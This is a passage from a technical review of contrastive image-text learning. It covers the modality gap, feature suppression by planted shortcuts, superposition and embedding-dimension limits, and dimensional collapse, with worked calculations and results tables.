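Much of the apparent conflict with the MAD results comes from the different ways the studies measured the gap. Schrodi and colleagues used distances to judge whether it had closed. If an offset were the only difference between Fahim and colleagues' two encoders, a distance of 0.06 would give an RMG below 0.01, which is almost complete closure. The digit models might also have been linearly separable with full captions.

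The difference between captions and images still seems to affect the size of the gap. Liang and colleagues' rotated model and Fahim and colleagues' image-only model both started with almost no gap and trained on MS COCO photographs. The gap reached 0.75 in the rotated model, which trained with captions, and 0.06 in the image-only model, which trained with identical images. This comparison is only suggestive, because the rotated model used the whole training set and the image-only model used 2,048 images.

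The settings differ in several other ways:

- **Dimension.** Fahim and colleagues used 512 dimensions, while some of the MAD models had only 12 to 18. This could make the digit models' gaps easier to close.
- **Batch size.** The MAD models used batches of 128, probably the same as in the image-only run, so batch size is an unlikely explanation.
- **Temperature.** Liang and colleagues fixed it at 0.01, which favours a gap. Fahim and colleagues list no temperature for the image-only run, so its effect there is hard to judge.
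- **Dataset size and stopping point.** The image-only model memorised 2,048 photographs and stopped at zero loss, where there is almost no force left to close a gap. In MAD, different images can share a full caption, so the loss cannot reach zero.

An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by training a MAD image encoder with a partner that receives the same image, its full caption, or a caption naming only one random attribute. For each kind of input, the experiment would use 3, 16 and 512 dimensions, fixed temperatures of 0.01 and 0.1, and starting gaps near zero and near one. It would keep the batch size and number of steps the same and record both measures of the gap throughout training.

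| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Initial cones | The final gap depends mainly on the starting gap |
| Temperature during training | The gap is large at 0.01 and small at 0.1, even for identical images |
| Unused dimensions | The gap grows with embedding size, even for identical images |
| Uncertain pairing | One-attribute captions produce a much larger gap than identical images at every size and temperature |

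## Planted shortcuts and suppressed features

A shortcut is an easy signal that lets a model match pairs without learning the concepts the experimenter intended. Feature suppression occurs when a model fails to encode a usable concept because another concept already solves the training task. Fahim and colleagues' encoders learned to match 2,048 pairs of identical photographs almost perfectly. In principle, a model could do this while ignoring nearly everything in the pictures, because eleven yes-or-no properties are enough to give each photograph a different code.

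Researchers study suppression by planting a signal of known size in both halves of every pair and measuring what the model still learns about the other features. The early experiments, from 2020 and 2021, used images without captions.

### Digits on photographs

In *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, Chen, Luo and Li (2020) worked with SimCLR, which trains an image encoder on pairs of altered copies of the same picture. The alterations are random crops and colour changes, and the loss is a version of InfoNCE. The colour changes matter because two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so the encoder could match them by colour alone. *Feature Dropout* (2022) builds on this idea by examining whether such alterations help because they stop one feature from suppressing others.

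In one experiment, Chen and colleagues pasted copies of a handwritten digit in nine places on each ImageNet photograph. An ideal encoder would learn both the digit and the object in the photograph. As the researchers increased the number of different digit images, linear probes identified the digit more accurately but the object much less accurately. A network trained with object labels on the same pictures was barely affected, so the digits had not simply covered up the objects.

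Another experiment placed two digits on a canvas 112 pixels wide. One was always 20 pixels wide, and the other ranged from 20 to 80. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes for the fixed-size digit.

| Width of the other digit | SimCLR, temperature 0.05 | SimCLR, temperature 0.2 | Trained with labels | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 97.8% | 98.7% | 99.1% | 16.5% |
| 40 | 96.2% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
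| 50 | 96.5% | 87.5% | 99.2% | 16.6% |
| 60 | 88.5% | 24.9% | 99.1% | 16.6% |
| 80 | 39.9% | 20.3% | 99.0% | 16.5% |

At a temperature of 0.2, accuracy for the small digit fell almost to that of an untrained network, even though the digit never changed size. Accuracy for the larger digit stayed above 97% throughout. The small digit's accuracy dropped only when the other digit was much larger and therefore easier to use. Having several objects in a picture did not cause the drop, since SimCLR still reached about 99% when it trained on canvases with eight digits of equal size.

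### Counting random bits

A pasted digit carries an unknown amount of information because handwriting varies, so Chen and colleagues also added $n$ extra channels to each image, alongside red, green and blue. Each extra channel was either all zeros or all ones, so together they formed a random $n$-bit code. Both copies of an image had the same code, and the crops and colour changes didn't alter it.

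A planted shortcut of fewer than 15 bits made encoders trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ignore the pictures completely. The effect was just as strong on ImageNet. Other contrastive losses, larger batches and a memory of earlier embeddings did not prevent it.

A simple count shows why so few bits suffice. In a batch of $B$ pairs, the expected number of other pairs with the same code as a given pair is

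$$\frac{B-1}{2^n}$$

Suppose that an encoder reads only the code and separates different codes completely. If $K$ other pairs share the code, the softmax divides its probability equally among $K+1$ candidates, and the loss is $\ln(K+1)$. For a batch of 128, the averages are:

| Shared bits | Other pairs with the same code | Chance that the code is unique in the batch | Loss from reading only the code |
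|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 127 | 0% | 4.85 |
| 4 | 7.9 | under 0.1% | 2.14 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 37% | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 88% | 0.08 |
| 14 | 0.008 | 99% | 0.005 |

The last column is also the most that the loss could still fall if the model learned anything else. At 7 bits, learning what is in the picture can still lower the loss somewhat, because it helps the model distinguish pairs that share a code. At 14 bits, it can lower the loss very little, because so few pairs share a code.

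The gradients also shrink as the code gains bits. If $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct match, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matching pair's similarity has magnitude $(1-p)/\tau$. For a model that uses only the code, $1-p$ averages 0.99 with no bits, 0.37 with 7 bits and 0.004 with 14 bits.

A larger batch helps very little, because each extra bit doubles the batch size needed to keep the same number of collisions. Chen and colleagues point out that 30 bits would require a batch size of more than a billion.

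The count depends on the model learning the code first, which is likely here because the code is the same at every pixel and the photographs are much harder to interpret. The extra bits did far less harm to a variational autoencoder, which must rebuild its input from a compressed version, because the code does not help it reconstruct the rest of the picture.

### An optimal encoder can ignore a concept

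In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) trained SimCLR on Hermann and Lampinen's Trifeature dataset. Each image combines three independent concepts, showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours and one of ten textures. The dataset has 100 images of each of the 1,000 combinations. The researchers left out the usual colour changes during training, which would have made colour unreliable.

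They also defined suppression exactly. An encoder suppresses shape if its embeddings have the same distribution for every shape, so no probe can predict shape better than chance. An encoder distinguishes shape if the embeddings of different shapes never overlap.

Their first proposition is that, with unlimited mismatched examples, one encoder can minimize the InfoNCE loss while suppressing a concept and another can minimize it while distinguishing that concept. The proof constructs both encoders, assuming that each concept is a point drawn uniformly from a sphere, that the concepts are independent, and that the embeddings lie on a sphere of the same dimension. The first encoder outputs only the colour point, so it suppresses shape. The two copies of a picture have the same colour, so alignment is perfect. Colours cover the sphere evenly, so the spread is perfect too, and the loss is at its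 minimum. The second encoder outputs only the shape point, so it distinguishes shape, and it has the same loss.

This does not contradict the theorem of Daunhawer and colleagues, which assumes an embedding with room for all the content. The embedding in the construction above has room for only one concept, so the result is partly due to limited space. The proposition also does not establish which of the optimal encoders training will find.

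Robinson and colleagues compared 33 Trifeature encoders trained with different settings. Encoders with a lower contrastive loss were generally better at colour and worse at shape and texture. The researchers found the same pattern in seven encoders trained on photographs with pasted digits, where those with a lower loss were better at recognising digits and worse at recognising objects. One weakness of the comparison is that they calculated every loss at a temperature of 0.5, which favours encoders trained at that temperature, and temperature also affects which concepts an encoder learns.

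### Temperature and harder negatives

At high temperatures, the Trifeature encoders represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture and made colour worse.

Temperature can strongly affect how much an encoder gains from representing all three concepts instead of only colour. A rough calculation assumes a batch of 512, the size Robinson and colleagues used, and evenly spaced directions for the ten values of each concept. About 51 other pictures in the batch share any given picture's colour. At a temperature of 0.05, an encoder that represents all three concepts equally has a loss about 3.6 lower than one that represents only colour. At 0.5, the difference is only about 0.3, because the softmax is so flat that separating pictures of the same colour brings little benefit.

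Low temperatures also shift weight in the loss towards the most similar mismatched examples, or "hard negatives". Suppose an encoder mostly represents colour, and a red circle has similarity 0.9 to a red square and 0.1 to a blue square. At a temperature of 0.5, the red square gets about five times as much weight as the blue one. At 0.05, it gets nearly nine million times as much. Training then concentrates on distinguishing pictures of the same colour. Robinson and colleagues got similar results when they kept the temperature fixed and sampled harder negatives.

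Their second proposition explains why the encoder loses colour. If an encoder only has to tell apart examples of the same colour, the best encoder spreads the red pictures evenly over the whole sphere and does the same with the blue ones. The embeddings then have the same distribution for every colour, which is the definition of suppression. Harder negatives can therefore make an encoder learn a concept it had neglected but suppress the one it had been using.

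### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted the encoder to learn neglected concepts better without this trade-off. Their method, implicit feature modification (IFM), weakens whatever currently distinguishes a pair and trains the encoder on both the original and the weakened version. IFM modifies the embeddings, so nobody has to edit the pictures or know which concept is the shortcut.

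Let $v$ be the embedding of a picture, $v^+$ the embedding of its match and $v_i^-$ those of the mismatched examples. The method looks for the small changes to $v^+$ and $v_i^-$, each of length at most $\varepsilon$, that increase the loss the most. The gradient of the loss with respect to each $v_i^-$ points along $v$, and the gradient with respect to $v^+$ points along $-v$. The worst changes are therefore

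$$v^+ \rightarrow v^+ - \varepsilon v, \qquad v_i^- \rightarrow v_i^- + \varepsilon v$$

Because $v$ has length one, its similarity to the match falls by exactly $\varepsilon$ and its similarity to each mismatched example rises by $\varepsilon$. The modified loss is

$$\ell_\varepsilon = -\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{(s_i^-+\varepsilon)/\tau}}$$

where $s^+$ and $s_i^-$ are the original similarities. Training minimizes the average of this and the ordinary loss. The additional computation is negligible.

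In the two-pair example from the start of the report, with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 and a temperature of 0.1, setting $\varepsilon = 0.1$ changes the similarities to 0.7 and 0.3. The loss rises about sevenfold, from 0.0025 to 0.018, and pairs that the model had practically solved produce a noticeable gradient again.

On Trifeature, IFM with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ improved linear probes for colour, shape and texture at all three temperatures tested. On photographs with pasted digits, it improved object recognition only slightly and did not harm digit recognition. The gains on ordinary photographs were also small. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

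IFM's formula requires a wider margin between matches and mismatches, but the encoder can get that margin from any concept, including the shortcut. If a planted code separates all pairs widely enough, the modified loss is also close to zero.

### Identifiers in images and captions

Bleeker, Hendriksen and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating and Reducing Shortcuts in Vision-Language Representation Learning*, extended these experiments to image-caption pairs. They drew a six-digit number in MNIST digits across the top of each image and added the same number to the end of each caption. They picked new handwritten examples of the digits each time, so an encoder could not rely on memorising particular strokes. They added the numbers after any other changes to the image, because those changes could have removed them.

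The images came from Flickr30k (31,000 photographs) and MS COCO (123,287), each with five captions per image. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model for five epochs and trained VSE++, a smaller image-caption model, from scratch for 30. VSE++ normally uses a different loss, but here both models used InfoNCE.

They compared several kinds of training data:

- With no identifiers, the models provided a baseline.
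- With unique identifiers, the number alone was enough to match every image to its captions.
- With identifiers on only one side, the number was visible but useless for matching.
- With $n$ bits, each pair in a batch received a random number from a range of about $2^n$ values, so some pairs could share one.

Adding identifiers to only the images or only the captions did not lower CLIP's retrieval scores and lowered those of VSE++ slightly at most. The digits therefore did not hide much of the original content.

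After training on pairs with unique identifiers, both models retrieved perfectly when the test images and captions also had identifiers. Without them, VSE++ failed completely and CLIP did worse than before fine-tuning. In the $n$-bit runs, scores without identifiers fell as the number of bits rose, while scores with identifiers improved. With zero bits, every pair had the same number, and CLIP's scores did not change. As expected from the count, the visible digits did harm only when they helped to tell pairs apart.

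The table shows retrieval scores without identifiers. Each score adds the percentages of searches with a correct result in the top one, five and ten, for both image-to-text and text-to-image search, so the maximum is 600.

| Model and dataset | Trained without identifiers | Trained with unique identifiers | With latent target decoding as well | With IFM as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
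| CLIP, MS COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, MS COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The VSE++ scores of 3.4 and 0.7 are near chance. Randomly ranking the usual test sets of 1,000 and 5,000 images would score about 3.2 and 0.6.

CLIP lost much more on MS COCO than on Flickr30k, possibly because MS COCO has about four times as many images and so gave the model more pairs to learn from over five epochs. CLIP may have lost abilities it already had because its embeddings have length one, so a larger shortcut component leaves less length for other features. Shifting weight to the identifier also improves alignment, because identifiers match exactly while captions describe an image imperfectly.

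### Rebuilding the caption

Latent target decoding is meant to keep the text encoder from discarding the caption's content. A small additional network takes the caption's embedding and predicts the vector that Sentence-BERT, a separate pretrained sentence encoder, produces for the same caption. The penalty grows with the distance between the prediction and that vector. An embedding that holds only the identifier would lead to poor predictions because it contains no information about the scene.

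Bleeker and colleagues either added this penalty to the contrastive loss or used it as a constraint. In the constrained version, they minimized

$$L_{\text{InfoNCE}} + \lambda\left(\frac{L_{\text{recon}}}{\eta}-1\right)$$

where $L_{\text{recon}}$ is the penalty and $\eta$ is the largest value they wanted to allow. The weight $\lambda$ rises automatically while the penalty is above $\eta$ and falls when it is below.

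The image encoder receives no such penalty, but it still has to align its embeddings with the caption embeddings. If a caption's embedding contains the scene as well as the identifier, the image encoder can match it more closely by encoding the scene too. This would explain why the method recovered about two-thirds of VSE++'s original score on Flickr30k, although it recovered only a fifth on MS COCO.

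IFM helped CLIP more than latent target decoding did, but it didn't help VSE++. The margin calculation suggests why. Suppose that in a batch of 128, identifiers make matching embeddings identical and mismatched ones perpendicular. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and a temperature of 0.05, the modified loss is still only about 0.000002, so learning the scene would barely lower the loss for a model trained from scratch. CLIP starts with embeddings that already describe the scene, and using them may be an easy way to gain some of the extra margin before the model relies on the identifiers.

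Bleeker and colleagues also present a theorem that contrastive training with several captions per image never produces an image embedding that contains everything the captions mention. The theorem is less informative than it sounds, because its proof assumes that training keeps only what the image shares with one caption, then shows that this is less than what the image shares with all of them. Their experiment does not test the claim, because all five captions of an image have the same identifier. They acknowledge that it remains unclear how much caption-specific information the models keep. The MAD digit models kept at least some, though they favoured the concept that captions always named.

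### Concepts that occur together

Planted identifiers are independent of everything else in the picture, but natural shortcuts are usually correlated with other concepts in it. For example, a model that recognises grass can often guess that the animal is a cow, so it gains less from learning to recognise the cow itself.

Suppose there are ten equally common animals and ten equally common backgrounds. If the two are independent, a model that already knows the background can lower its loss by up to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$ by learning the animal, given a very large batch. Now suppose that each background has its own usual animal, which appears 90% of the time, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. The possible reduction is then

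$$-0.9\ln 0.9 - 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{9} \approx 0.54$$

Three-quarters of the incentive has gone, although the animal is just as visible as before. The incentive that remains comes mainly from unusual combinations.

Recent evidence from large models is consistent with this. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) finds that CLIP's accuracy correlates strongly with how much more often two concepts occur together in its training captions than they would by chance. This does not show that one concept suppressed the other, since a model may do badly on combinations because it has rarely seen them. The study also infers what images show from their captions and relies on image generators for its tests.

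Other work looks for the cause in the choice of training data. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) reports that adding more data with explicit captions failed to solve the problem in a controlled comparison with audio clips and captions, and attributes this to the structure of the data. That fits the counting argument, because naming a concept in more captions does little if a model can already tell the clips in a batch apart without it. The paper contrasts its focus on data structure with remedies that leave the dataset unchanged, such as a 2024 method by Zhang and colleagues that takes an example's negatives from its own cluster.

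It is also unclear how much a learned temperature helps. In the simulation by Gui and colleagues, a learned temperature kept unshared noise out of the embeddings, but both shared variables came from the same normal distribution and appeared unmixed in the inputs, so neither was an easier shortcut than the other. Bleeker and colleagues let CLIP adjust its temperature during fine-tuning, and the identifiers still displaced much of what it had learned before.

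### Suppressed or only weakly encoded

Robinson and colleagues define a suppressed concept as one that leaves no trace in the embeddings. Retrieval scores can be the same for a suppressed concept and a weakly encoded one, whose trace is too small to affect similarity much.

Suppose 99% of an embedding's squared length encodes the identifier and 1% encodes the scene. For an image and a caption with the same identifier, the similarity is 1 if the scenes match and 0.99 if the scene components are perpendicular. A linear probe can recover the scene perfectly if the embedding contains no noise, because it can give the small component a large weight. But if removing the identifiers leaves random values in the larger component, these will change the similarity by much more than 0.01, and retrieval will be close to chance.

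The collapse of VSE++ therefore shows that its similarity scores no longer depended usefully on the scene once the identifiers were gone, but the embeddings may still have contained information about the scene. A better test would give every test image and caption the same identifier, so that the identifier could not affect the ranking and even a weak scene component could decide it. If retrieval remained at chance, a probe trained on the embeddings could check for scene information that the similarity scores do not reflect.

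The image-only experiments did use probes, but only linear ones. In the two-digit experiment, probe accuracy for the small digit was 39.9% at the lower temperature, so the encoder still represented it to some extent. At the higher temperature, accuracy was 20.3%, which is much closer to suppression because an untrained network already gave 16.5%. In Robinson and colleagues' photographs with pasted digits, training at high temperatures made the objects harder for a linear probe to identify than they had been with the encoder's random starting weights. A nonlinear probe might still have found some of the information that the linear probe missed.

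Whether a probe finds a concept also depends on which layer it is applied to. SimCLR passes the encoder's output through another small network before computing the loss, and researchers usually probe the encoder's output because it is more informative. A concept found in that output may be missing from the vectors that the loss compares.

A suppressed concept can seem present in an embedding if it is correlated with a concept the embedding does encode, as with hue and position in the rendered scenes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) shows that linear probes often reach high accuracy by using such correlations. This cannot happen between colour, shape and texture in Trifeature, because all combinations are equally common. In the example with animals and backgrounds, though, a probe could identify the animal 90% of the time from an embedding that encodes only the background.

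## More concepts than embedding dimensions

A model can also miss a concept because its embedding is too small to hold it. Robinson and colleagues' proof used an embedding that could hold only one concept, and Daunhawer and colleagues' rendered-scene models encoded object colour only when they had spare dimensions. With more concepts than dimensions, a model has to drop some concepts or let their directions overlap. Training can worsen the shortage by leaving some dimensions unused.

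### The original toy model

The standard toy model of superposition comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They imagined a large network with one neuron for each concept (they say "feature") and tested how much of its activity a narrower layer could store. The input $x$ has $n$ entries, one per concept. Each entry is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The model compresses $x$ to $m$ numbers and then rebuilds it:

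$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix is the direction of concept $i$. Training minimizes

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$, which the experimenter chooses, sets the cost of an error in concept $i$.

Without the ReLU, the model gives the $m$ most important concepts perpendicular directions and does not represent the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depends on how sparse the inputs are. Elhage and colleagues trained models with five concepts and two dimensions. When the inputs were dense, only the two most important concepts got a direction. At 80% sparsity, the model stored four concepts as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

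The reason is easiest to see when a single concept is active at full strength. The loss is then

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2+b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j\cdot W_i+b_j)^2$$

The left-hand sum falls as the model represents more concepts. The right-hand sum penalizes interference, which occurs when one active concept changes the model's output for another. The ReLU sets negative interference to zero, so concepts with opposite directions add no penalty, and a negative bias can remove small positive interference too. This filtering fails when overlapping concepts are active together, which happens less often in sparse data.

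Two concepts in one dimension are enough to work out the trade-off. Let the main concept have importance 1 and the extra one importance $I \le 1$, and let each be active with probability $p = 1-S$. If the model gives the dimension to the main concept and always predicts the average for the other, the expected loss is $I(p/3 - p^2/4)$. If it stores them in opposite directions without a bias, it makes errors only when both are active, and the expected loss is $(1+I)p^2/6$. Sharing is therefore better when

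$$p < \frac{4I}{2+5I}$$

Equally important concepts should share the dimension if each is active less than 57% of the time. If the extra concept's importance is only 0.1, the limit drops to 16%. Elhage and colleagues compared such solutions mathematically and also trained ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance. Both methods showed an abrupt switch between ignoring the extra concept and storing it.

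*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same model with equally important concepts and distinguishes partial from full representation. In the partial case, overlap lets the model represent more concepts than it has dimensions, but the model still leaves some out.

### What changes under a contrastive loss

In CLIP, a concept matters to the extent that it helps pick the right caption from the batch, which depends on what the captions mention and what the other concepts already reveal. Nobody sets this importance directly, because CLIP does not reconstruct its input.

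A contrastive model's embeddings also have length one, so if an image's embedding combines $k$ perpendicular concepts equally, its dot product with each concept's direction is only $1/\sqrt{k}$. In the original toy model, by contrast, adding a concept to an input leaves the others at full strength.

The similarities enter the softmax without a ReLU or bias to filter them. A positive overlap raises the probability of a wrong caption, and a negative overlap lowers it. Opposite directions are therefore useful for concepts that never occur together. If the concepts occur together, their directions cancel out, as in the original toy model.

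The values of a single concept never occur together, which affects how many dimensions they need. In *A Unified Geometric Framework for Weighted Contrastive Learning*, Vock, Duchesnay and Dufumier (2026) analysed a supervised contrastive loss in which inputs with the same label count as matches. With $C$ equally common classes and at least $C$ dimensions, the best solution puts each class at a single point, and the points form a regular simplex in which every pair has a cosine of $-1/(C-1)$. The simplex fills only $C-1$ dimensions. If each factor in the MAD digits had a simplex in its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, the 26 values would need 20 dimensions, slightly more than the 12 to 18 in some of the models that Schrodi and colleagues trained.

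Finally, a contrastive model has two encoders, so the text direction for "red" can differ from the image direction for red. Space in the embedding is still limited, as the next calculation shows.

### How much the directions must overlap

For $n$ unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, with $n > d$, the Welch bound is

$$\max_{i\neq j}\,\lvert\cos(w_i,w_j)\rvert \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

The derivation uses the $n \times n$ matrix of all the cosines. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues sum to $n$, and at most $d$ of them are above zero. The sum of their squares is smallest when those $d$ eigenvalues are equal, which gives $n^2/d$. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the diagonal and dividing by the $n(n-1)$ other entries therefore gives an average squared cosine of at least $(n-d)/(d(n-1))$, and the largest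 squared cosine must be at least as big as the average.

For three vectors in a plane, the bound is $\sqrt{1/(2\cdot 2)} = 0.5$. Three directions 120° apart reach it, with cosines of −0.5.

A similar argument works with two encoders. The matrix of scores between image directions and text directions still has rank at most $d$, so the same bound limits the unwanted scores relative to the matching ones.

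With 64 concepts in 16 dimensions, the bound is $\sqrt{48/(16\cdot 63)}$, or about 0.22. At a temperature of 0.07, a similarity of 0.22 gives a logit (the similarity divided by the temperature) of 3.1, so a wrong caption with this overlap gets $e^{3.1}$, or about 23, times the softmax weight of a perpendicular one. This is harmless if each image and caption contains one concept, because the right caption has a logit of 14.3. Even if all 63 wrong captions had a positive overlap of 0.22, which is geometrically impossible, the right one would still get a probability of 99.9%.

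Images with several concepts are harder. Suppose an image combines $k$ concepts equally, each caption names one concept, and all overlaps have size 0.22 and random signs. An absent concept then gets $k$ small contributions, each of size $0.22/\sqrt{k}$, which typically add up to 0.22 whatever $k$ is, while the score of a concept that is present falls as $k$ grows.

| Concepts in the image | Average logit of a present concept | Typical interference for an absent concept | Chance that an absent concept outscores a present one |
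|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 3.1 | 0% |
| 4 | 7.1 | 3.1 | 4% |
| 8 | 5.1 | 3.1 | 12% |
| 16 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 21% |

The percentages use a normal approximation. They are optimistic because only a perfectly even arrangement reaches the bound, and such arrangements exist only for some combinations of concepts and dimensions. With 64 random directions in 16 dimensions, the typical overlap is 0.25, but the worst pair has an absolute cosine of about 0.75.

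*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) shows a related decline in a large model. The similarity between an MS COCO photograph and the label of any one of its objects falls as the number of objects rises. Beyond six to eight objects, images of random noise are about as close to those labels as the photographs are. The paper attributes this to superposition, but similarity would also fall if the objects had perpendicular directions, because each object's share of the embedding would still shrink.

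A trained toy model can have an average overlap below the bound. In a replication of Elhage and colleagues' model, *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found 16 to 17 concepts in five dimensions, with a mean absolute cosine of 0.33, compared with a bound of 0.39 for 17 concepts. This is possible because the bound applies to the largest overlap and to the root mean square, and a few pairs of nearly opposite directions can account for much of the squared overlap that the bound requires.

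Embeddings of different concepts can also overlap completely for reasons other than a shortage of dimensions. In *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, concepts that never appear in captions all have the same text embedding. With a linear version of the loss, that shared embedding points directly away from the average image embedding.

### How many combinations fit

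The bound concerns pairs of directions, but a model also has to distinguish combinations of concepts. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) tested this without encoders in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They gave each of $n$ documents a unit vector and created a query for every pair of documents. They then adjusted all the vectors directly with InfoNCE until each query's two documents scored higher than all the others. In a toy image-text model, the documents would be captions that name one concept each, and the queries would be images containing two concepts.

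For each dimension $d$, they added documents until the optimization failed. The number at which it broke down followed a cubic curve closely:

$$n \approx -10.53 + 4.03d + 0.052d^2 + 0.0037d^3$$

The curve gives about 82 documents for 16 dimensions, so 64 concepts would fit if every image contained exactly two. Extrapolating it to 1,024 dimensions gives 4 million documents, but the experiments used only small dimensions.

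Weller and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the dimension. Suppose that each query scores its $k$ documents at least $2\gamma$ higher than all others. Two queries with different sets of documents must then be at least $2\gamma$ apart, so balls of radius $\gamma$ around the queries do not overlap. Comparing their total volume with that of a ball large enough to contain them gives

$$d \ge \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

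For 100 documents, pairs and $\gamma = 0.1$, this requires only four dimensions, whereas the optimization needed about 18.

Much of that difference comes from the training method. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem and cites an older result that $2k+1$ dimensions are enough for queries that each pick out $k$ documents, however many documents there are. For pairs, that means five dimensions. Each document can be given its own number $t$ and placed at $(1, t, t^2, t^3, t^4)$, scaled to length one. A query is a list of five coefficients, so its score with a document has the same sign as a polynomial of degree at most four, evaluated at that document's $t$. The polynomial $\varepsilon - (t-a)^2(t-b)^2$ is positive only near $a$ and $b$, so if $\varepsilon$ is positive and small enough, the query scores above zero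 only for those two documents.

Such a solution is useless at ordinary temperatures, because the scores of right and wrong documents hardly differ. Bangachev and colleagues therefore studied the margin $m$, where matches score at least $m$ and mismatches at most $-m$. For sets of $k$ documents, the best possible margin is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$ when $n$ is much larger than $k$. They proved that a margin of this order requires a number of dimensions proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, and that this many is enough. The required dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of concepts, but almost in proportion to how many appear together.

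In their experiments, a sigmoid loss, which scores each pair separately instead of using a softmax, led to solutions in far fewer dimensions than InfoNCE did after 100,000 steps. The cubic curve therefore describes what one training procedure achieved, and the space can hold more.

Preserving many detailed comparisons takes more dimensions than picking out a few matching items. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) considers triplets, each of which states that one item is closer to a second than to a third. When the embedding has far fewer dimensions than the space that generated the triplets, accuracy drops close to the 50% expected from guessing. In the synthetic tests, the original space had 128 to 1,024 dimensions.

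None of these experiments includes both an image encoder and a text encoder. No published experiment with a toy image-text model seems to systematically vary the number of concepts against the embedding dimension. The closest is *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), which trains CLIP-style transformers on synthetic scenes with up to two objects. It varies the number of concepts per object, the number of values per concept and the fraction of possible objects in the training data. In text retrieval, *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) does vary the dimension systematically, but without known concepts.

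### Unused dimensions

Dimensional collapse, which leaves some dimensions unused, is the opposite failure. To detect it, researchers compute the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much each coordinate varies and how strongly each pair varies together. Its singular values are the variances along a set of perpendicular axes, and a value near zero indicates an axis the model hardly uses. Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet and found that a number of its 128 singular values had dropped to zero. This was surprising because a contrastive loss pushes mismatched examples apart, which might be expected to spread the embeddings across all the dimensions.

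They identified two causes in linear networks. The simpler one is strong augmentation, meaning large random alterations to the two copies of an input. In a network with one layer, where the embedding is $z = Wx$, gradient descent changes the weights according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = WX, \qquad X = \hat\Sigma_0 - \hat\Sigma_1$$

$\hat\Sigma_0$ describes how much inputs differ from one another, and $\hat\Sigma_1$ how much the two copies of one input differ, both weighted by the softmax. If the copies differ more than the inputs along some direction, $X$ has a negative eigenvalue. If that eigenvalue is $-a$ and stays fixed, the weight along its eigenvector shrinks as $e^{-at}$. Jing and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network with 16 input dimensions, where singular values of the weight matrix vanished when they added strong noise to eight of the dimensions. Captions that misstate a concept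 could have a similar effect, because they make that concept differ between an image and its caption.

Collapse can also happen with weak augmentation if the network has more than one layer. Jing and colleagues call this implicit regularization, because gradient descent favours solutions with few dimensions although the loss has no such term. In a network $z = W_2W_1x$, the two matrices come to align, and their paired singular values grow as

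$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt} = a\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2, \qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt} = a\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where $a$ is positive and depends on the data. If the two are equal, each grows at a rate of $a\sigma^3$, so directions that start small fall far behind. Suppose that one direction starts at 0.2 and another at 0.1, with the same fixed $a$. By the time the larger one reaches 2, the smaller has only reached 0.115. In a single layer, the larger would have stayed exactly twice as large.

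Jing and colleagues acknowledge that these equations, which describe linear networks, don't fully explain nonlinear ones. When they trained SimCLR without the projector (the small network between the encoder and the loss), the encoder's output collapsed, and a linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet was 51.5%, compared with 66.5% with it. Applying the loss to only some of the encoder's output coordinates, still without a projector, raised the accuracy to 62.7%.

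Later work found that a high learning rate can also cause collapse. In *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes*, Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón (2025) adjusted 50 random points in 50 dimensions with InfoNCE at a temperature of 0.1. The points spread out at learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1 but collapsed onto a line at a rate of 1. They can get stuck there because the gradient is zero when all embeddings are identical or lie on one line through the origin. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that a probabilistic variant of SimCLR had nearly twice as many dominant components as the ordinary version on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs.

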